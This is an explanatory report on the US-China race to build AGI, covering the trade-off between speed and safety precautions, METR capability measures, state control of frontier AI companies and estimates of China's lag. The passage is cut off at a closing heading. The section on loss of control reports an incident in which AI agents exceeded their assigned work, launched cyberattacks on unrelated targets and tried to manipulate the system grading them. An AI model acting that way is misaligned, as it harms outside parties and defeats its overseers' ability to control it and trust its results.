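# State competition for AGI and the trade-off between lead time and catastrophic risk

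## The race to build AGI and why speed can cost safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant mental work people do. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat this effort as a contest between states, above all the United States and China. Precautions against dangerous AI take time, and a developer that takes more of them may let a rival catch up. Developers that want to build AGI first therefore have a reason to take fewer precautions.

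This definition of AGI follows *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND. It is based on which work AI can take over, and leaves open whether such a system would think as people do. Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI would be a sharp break from existing AI and bring far greater rewards. That assumption matters because, if capability rises in small steps instead, whoever gets there first may gain little more than a few months' head start with products that everybody soon has.

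Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all such work; some papers call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI. People who expect it soon after AGI usually think it will come through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, and in that broad sense it has already begun. But in full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks current systems cannot do this but may be able to in the near future.

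Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough to sustain the acceleration without more computing power. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. But researchers also need chips to run their experiments, and a shortage of chips could hold back progress however many AI systems are doing research. So AI could take over all AI research without superintelligence following.

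Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an episode in July 2026 in which a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond their assigned work, launched cyber activity against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system that was grading them. The episode, known as the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, did little tangible damage. The agents acted against human intentions, but the incident fell well short of people being unable to correct or stop them. People disagree sharply about how soon that might happen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a reasonable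 chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. The more common view, even among people who work on these risks professionally, is that the extreme risks are a few years away.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, record how long they take, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than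 people on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continues, time horizons will grow about tenfold in a year.

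The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked an earlier METR analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The reworked analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

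Most of the tasks behind METR's chart are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment, which these tasks leave out. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At OpenAI, agents in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that they succeed half the time only on tasks of a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such company data that extrapolations of METR's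 chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He has a point about current ability, but the same OpenAI figures were 23 and 13 per cent in March, so AI is improving quickly at the messier work too.

AI may now be helping people solve problems that they had not solved alone. Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's in-house mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the company's model, Claude.

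It is harder to say how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the acceleration attributed to the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these findings. OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

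### Companies and states

Two races are under way. The first is an ordinary commercial race, in which companies compete for customers, staff and investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead it from the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the Chinese companies behind them. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win.

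In the second race, governments compete for military and geopolitical advantage. President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Governments influence the race through export controls on chips, restrictions on investment and support for domestic industry, rather than by training the leading models themselves. The European Union has similar measures, but the United States and China are the main competitors.

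Some formal models do not separate competition between countries from competition between companies. Abraham and colleagues, for example, have two countries choose how fast to go and assume that each country's companies follow. In 2026, companies still mostly decide when to train and release models. The United States and China may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading their use through its economy.

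Still, each race makes the other harder to slow. An American company might accept a limit that applied equally to all its American competitors, and the government could impose one by law. But that limit would not apply to companies in China, and no authority has the power to impose one on both countries. Amodei wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but he concedes that American firms can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese firms allows, and that lead is a matter of months.

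### What precautions cost

Suppose a company has just trained a model more capable than any before it. The fastest course is to immediately start selling the model and using it to research its successor. Every precaution delays this or uses resources that could have helped the company move faster.

By the time evaluators understand a model well, it may no longer be the one to worry about. A single METR time-horizon evaluation involves about a thousand runs, and people must then check the suspicious ones for cheating by the model. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. A deeper investigation takes far longer. During an 11-week study like the one at Anthropic, the time horizons of the best models grow by some 60 per cent at the current doubling rate.

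Releasing a model in stages also takes time. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and use by outsiders, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The company has also begun to write safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require similar documentation before developers continue any advanced training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases and that the company has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time.

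Safety work also competes with capabilities work for people and chips. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, and the engineers who are good at it are often also good at making models more capable. When Anthropic decided in November 2026 to put more effort into safety, dozens of these engineers changed teams and more than 100 other employees began to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Security draws on the same resources. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make it harder for anyone to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Computing power used to monitor a model or attack it in tests cannot be used to train the next one.

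Speed and safety do not always conflict. Customers prefer models that follow instructions, so some safety work also helps a developer compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, although he also warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Abraham and colleagues allow that a rushed programme might even lose momentum by causing small accidents and provoking a public backlash. The trade-off begins once a developer has taken the precautions that also serve its own interests. Further precautions slow it down, and its customers may never notice the reduction in risk.

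It is uncertain how much extra time reduces the risk of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the odds of people losing control of a model are not fixed, but depend on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, extra months of safety work can meaningfully reduce the risk. If the known methods do not work on much more capable systems, the same delay reduces the risk less, and a developer gives up part of its lead for little added safety.

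### Why a catastrophe would fall on rivals too

In most contests, reckless competitors hurt themselves. A yacht crew that carries too much sail capsizes its own boat, and the other crews sail on. A drug company that skimps on trials harms its patients and then its shareholders, while its competitors gain its customers.

The worst outcomes of a race to AGI would harm others besides the party that caused them. An AI system that people could not stop would not necessarily stay within the country that built it, nor would an engineered disease made with its help. Abraham and colleagues model this as a loss that both countries suffer whenever either has chosen the risky, accelerated path. They also give the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt the technology once it exists. Losing to a careful rival is therefore disappointing, but a careless win by either country could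 be disastrous for both.

A developer that speeds up keeps most of the benefit but shares the danger with everyone else, so it will tend to take more risk than the world as a whole would choose. Slowing down alone cannot make a developer safe, because its safety also depends on how other developers behave.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Game theory provides the usual vocabulary for situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to meet at seven but forgot to settle where, and neither can reach the other. Each can go to the park, which both prefer, or to the station. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff, meaning how good the outcome is for her, and the second is Ben's.

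| | Ben goes to the park | Ben goes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes to the park** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana goes to the station** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. If Ben goes to the station, Ana's best response is the station, since 2 is better than 0. If he goes to the park, her best response is the park. In a Nash equilibrium, every party is making a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two Nash equilibria, one where Ana and Ben both go to the park and one where they both go to the station.

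Meeting at the station shows that an equilibrium can be stable without being good. Both people would rather meet at the park, but neither gains by going there alone, because the other would still be at the station.

Each country racing to build AGI can go carefully or go fast. The payoffs combine the value of arriving first, the chance of doing so and the harm from a catastrophe. The size of these quantities determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, however, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. Once the rival has taken the risky path, their model assigns the full harm of a catastrophe to both countries, even if the careful one gets to AGI first. Going carefully would therefore lower a country's chance of winning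 without making it any safer.

That is a strong assumption, because two reckless projects may well be more dangerous than one, and a careful winner might prevent some of the harm that a reckless winner would cause. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew with the number of countries that accelerate. Caution would then keep some of its value against a rival who is racing, and racing would no longer automatically be the best response.

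## Why states may take control of frontier AI

The US government has mostly dealt with the companies that make frontier models, the most capable AI models, by buying from them and asking them to cooperate voluntarily. But in June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Some forecasters expect the government to eventually run AGI development itself.

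### Degrees of state control

Regulation sets rules for every developer, but in its mildest form participation is voluntary, as it is under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models count as powerful based on their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

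States can influence individual AI companies through contracts and export controls. An army that buys a model can negotiate how it may use the model, and an export control requires a company to get a licence before sharing its technology with foreigners.

Soft nationalization is an increase in state control over private AI companies without state ownership. Convergence Analysis, a research group, used the term in 2024 and listed thirteen sets of measures that the US government might combine. They include monitoring the daily work of AI companies, restricting their customers, classifying their research and limiting where their staff may work. Each could pass for ordinary regulation, but together they would let officials make many of a company's important decisions while it remained privately owned.

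In a central project, a single state-directed effort to build AGI replaces or absorbs the competing companies. Under outright ownership, the state takes over the companies themselves, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman urged in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

| Degree | What the state decides | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules for all developers | Government access to new models before release | In place, but voluntary |
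| Contracts and export controls | Terms of military use; which foreigners get access | Export licences for two Anthropic models | Imposed and lifted in June 2026 |
| Soft nationalization | Who gets new models; how companies do sensitive research | NSA request to pause cryptography research | Requested; the companies announced no pause |
| Central project | The whole development effort | A "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Proposed to Congress in 2024; none exists |
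| Outright ownership | Everything, as owner | Nationalization of AI companies | Proposed by commentators |

A government can own shares in a company without controlling it. In 2025 the US government converted chip subsidies into a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel but took no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Officials have discussed similar stakes in AI companies, mainly as a way to share the profits with the public. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported in June that the treasury secretary wanted the shares to fund savings accounts, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI had first suggested the idea, but most of the industry was unenthusiastic. When asked in October whether the government would invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says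 US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A passive stake like the one in Intel would give the government less influence over AI than it gained in June through an export control letter.

### The argument for a takeover

The best-known forecast of a central project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site, with the companies taking part through contracts or a joint venture. The government would direct the work without necessarily owning the companies.

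The case for expecting something like this has four premises:

1. AGI would have decisive military uses.
2. Companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies.
3. Governments do not leave such capabilities in private hands.
4. The government has the power to take control.

If all four premises are true, a state takeover looks likely once officials believe that AGI is near. But each has a weaker version that is easier to defend, and the weaker versions support a lesser degree of control.

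**Military uses.** AI is already useful to armed forces. In February 2026 the Pentagon was negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI over battlefield uses including drone swarms and cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*. Codebreaking is another use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used a Claude model to find better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

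A government has more reason to take over frontier AI companies if the first country with AGI could overpower all the others. Otherwise, it can buy useful AI from them, just as armies buy trucks and satellite images without taking over the suppliers. It is uncertain whether AGI would give a country that much power, but officials may act on the belief that it would. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that US policy circles under President Biden increasingly embraced the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance. His administration responded mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and left American companies to build the models.

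States may take control of frontier AI to protect it from foreign spies. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a government project would need, the American consultancy Gladstone AI concluded that the leading American companies' data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, partly because they depend on components made in China. It also found that it might be impossible to add adequate security after the data centres were built. There is less evidence of actual theft. During the export control dispute in June, a report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the report had a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

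Companies may be easy to spy on, but a government project might be too. The Manhattan Project was an army programme with guarded sites, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The government could also help companies defend themselves, or require them to, without running their research. Poor security at companies is therefore a reason for state involvement, but only a weak reason for a central government project.

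Governments insist on controlling powerful weapons, but they have often done so without owning the manufacturer. Private firms design and build American fighter aircraft and missiles, while the state decides who may buy them and how to use them. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for state control of frontier AI, since no government lets a company own them. Yet even in the Manhattan Project, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors under contract.

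AI also differs from plutonium in having an enormous civilian market. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), an opinion piece, puts capital spending on AI at about $450 billion in 2025 and a projected $700–870 billion in 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A government that bought the company would also take on its spending commitments, which reportedly include at least $518 billion for computing over the coming decade. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that the company cannot cancel about 80 per cent of this. A state that expected AGI to decide its survival might buy the company anyway, but contracts and licences would give it much of the same control for far less money.

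Marc Andreessen has said that Biden officials told him AI would be a matter of two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund start-ups. He was paraphrasing private meetings, and he invests in start-ups. The policy he described would have amounted to soft nationalization, but the Biden administration never enacted it. Public calls for state control are also weak evidence that it is coming. Adam Thierer, who opposes such control, observes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings such calls.

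China's government has not taken over its AI industry either. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot is a start-up with private investors, and Alibaba is a listed company. All three compete for customers. They have also published the weights of many of their models, so anyone, including Americans, can download them. The government would be unlikely to allow this if it regarded the models as decisive weapons. It does regulate AI more tightly than the American government does, and requires companies to register public chatbots before launching them. It could also take control quickly, since Chinese companies have little legal protection against the state.

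### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Whether the US government has the power to take control of frontier AI depends partly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the act's three surviving parts, called titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains various other powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The president therefore cannot use the act to seize an AI company.

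In 2023 President Biden used Title VII to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, a requirement that Trump later withdrew. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with much stronger action. The company's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reported that the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

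Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. What he could have compelled under it depends on what he asked for, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains:

- **Priority access.** The government could require Anthropic to serve it before other customers. This power is well established, and agencies already use it to buy software.
- **Claude without the contractual limits.** The government could argue that it wants the same model on different terms, and the act lets the president allocate services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service, so that the government is demanding a product it sells to nobody. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the act slightly favours the government.
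- **A retrained Claude.** An order to train the safety restrictions out of the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. The act does not clearly authorise such demands, and courts are sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague wording. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if choices about training count as expression.

By this reasoning, an order to build AGI would be even harder to defend, because it would demand a product that does not yet exist. The DPA funding that the Pentagon requested for the 2027 fiscal year, about $30.4 billion, is also a small fraction of what companies are spending on AI.

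Congress may narrow these powers. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump was still using its funding powers for oil production in late October.

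After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, he designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain, which barred it from military contracts. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the courts would strike down the designation. In September a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted that military operations might fail if an overly restricted model shut down unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

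This was a contract dispute that ended with the government refusing to buy. It does show that the Pentagon will not readily let a supplier decide how it may use AI, and that a government can punish a company severely without taking control of it. Hegseth probably did not think Claude was indispensable, since he banned it and other companies were willing to accept his terms.

### From export controls to a say over customers

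On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a publicly available version of the same technology. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials acted after Amazon's chief executive passed on a researcher's warning that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and launch cyberattacks. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone.

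The legal basis for the export controls was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, Mondaq, 2026) points out that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. A customer of Anthropic sued, but lawsuits take time, and the government had got much of what it wanted by the end of the month.

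On 26 June the commerce secretary let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing future models and to report malicious activity. OpenAI, which was under no such order, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of officials choosing customers.

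An export control on one company had given the government a say over which Americans could use new models, and this control had spread to a second company without a second order. This is an early and partial form of soft nationalization. It covered the release of finished models, but the companies could still decide what to train next.

Another official request, which became public in early December, did concern research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their work on cryptography. Any further research would go through small, tightly defined teams that coordinated with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Both companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols and reported them to the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause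 and said they were consulting closely with officials on what to disclose, but argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

If the companies had accepted the NSA's terms, an intelligence agency would have supervised part of their research, a clear case of soft nationalization. Their reply suggests they still felt free to refuse. But nothing in the reports indicates that the NSA backed its request with a legal order, and the companies might respond differently to one. The events of June suggest that the government finds it easier to stop a company from doing something than to make it do something new. A central project would need the power to make companies do new work, or the willing cooperation of the companies and their researchers.

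### How the forecasts stand

No central project exists as of December 2026, but Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028. He was right that security officials would become much more involved. The NSA now decides which models deserve special treatment, and the commerce secretary has approved lists of their users. But competing companies still train the models, and the government has announced no plan to merge the companies.

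The official proposal closest to his forecast came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give goods for the programme the highest priority rating under the DPA. Despite the comparison, the plan would have paid private companies to go faster without requiring them to merge. It would have become a central project only if the government had also taken charge of their research.

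Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that soft nationalization was more likely than a single government project, because the companies were too large and too entangled with the rest of the economy for the government to absorb easily, and because American politicians generally favoured private competition. It also argued that the government cared mainly about specific concerns such as cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to the technology, and could control these without owning the companies. It expected officials to add measures step by step and to resort to full nationalization only if these failed.

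This argument treats AI too much like other industries. Legal and financial obstacles that look insurmountable in normal times might not stop a government that feared for its survival. The forecast therefore depends on how frightened officials become, and how fast. If their alarm grows over several years, they will have time to try milder measures first. After a sudden shock, they could go straight to a central project. Events in 2026 fit the gradual version better, but officials were reacting to cyber risks, and no government has yet had to respond to AGI.

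### Who benefits from the story of a race

The four premises gain much of their urgency from the belief that China is racing the United States to AGI. American companies have helped spread that belief, and some have profited from it. *Transformer* traces the belief to 2017, when the State Council announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. It reportedly manages more than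 $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would benefit from the build-out he had called for.

The story may still be true, and the companies might have won the contracts without it. People often invest in what they sincerely believe, and companies can benefit from citing a rival that is real. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the organisations that shaped Biden's China policy. Still, this history is a reason to look for evidence of Chinese intentions that does not come from American companies with a commercial interest in the story. The evidence from Abraham and colleagues suggests that China may care more about spreading AI than about building the best models, which does not fit well with the story of a race to AGI.

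Companies may also have selfish reasons to invite state involvement. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) recounts that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of welcoming it as protection from lawsuits and financial trouble. Neither Amodei nor Altman has called for nationalization, and Palantir itself earns part of its revenue from government contracts.

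For most of the time that companies have promoted the idea of an AI race between states, they have wanted government contracts and lighter rules, and the idea has served them well. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed voluntary, non-binding safety commitments at the White House. A president who believes in the race may conclude that the state should take charge of it, but Trump has so far concluded that American companies will win if the government mostly leaves them alone.

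## How large the lead is and whether it would survive a slowdown

Lead time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. It has to be forecast, because nobody yet knows when a Chinese company will match the best American model of December 2026. Researchers can measure only the lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The two numbers are equal as long as the lag stays constant. If the follower lost its supply of chips, the lead time would grow immediately, but the measured lag would not change until the follower's next models came out late.

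### Percentages, chips and robots

Public debate often relies on other measures, which can make the gap look very different. In April 2026 the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and Fortune (2026) wrote that China had nearly closed it. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

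Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences matter. If the leader is *d* points ahead, its expected share of the votes is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead corresponds to winning about 56 per cent of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave that share unchanged but shrink the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent, so expressing the gap as a percentage of the score has no useful meaning. Two models can also split the votes this closely and still differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini by about the same margin, although mini models do quite a bit worse on some other tests.

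The United States looks much further ahead in computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1. China leads on some measures of deployment, meaning how widely a country uses AI and automation. For example, it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Neither figure measures how capable each country's models are. Two countries' models can be close in capability even when one country has far more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hurt a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run, since a company can still gather enough chips for one good model.

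Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear China is catching up often point to advantages that do little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory needed to turn the extra power into AI.

Tests of the models themselves also disagree. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3's benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that China had caught up. But a joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations.

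The measured gap also depends on the test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best Chinese model recently scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best American one scored 65. In September the best open-weight model was three points behind on that index. The gap grew partly because Anthropic released a stronger model and partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

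### Estimates in months

Epoch AI has the most thorough estimate of the lag, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds when the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

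Most newer estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI made this comparison with the same index. NDTV reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute looked at Chinese models such as GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used only cybersecurity tasks.

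| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, time horizons | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
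| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

Mozilla's figure is close to Epoch's, although Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The lag seems to have shrunk in the first half of 2026, at least outside cybersecurity, but it may now be growing again. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship model was due that month and may slip into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

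Epoch dates each model from its public release, which may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It adds two months to account for this, a personal estimate that would bring the lead to about nine months. Release dates can also overstate a lead. The China scholar Matt Sheehan recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out how to approve them. Part of the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 may therefore have been regulatory delay.

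People have also made direct forecasts of when China will match Mythos, the AI model that alarmed Washington in April 2026. A co-founder of Zhipu promised a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, and IAPS, an American think tank, expects one in February 2027. Those dates imply a lead of roughly eight to ten months.

### What seven months is worth

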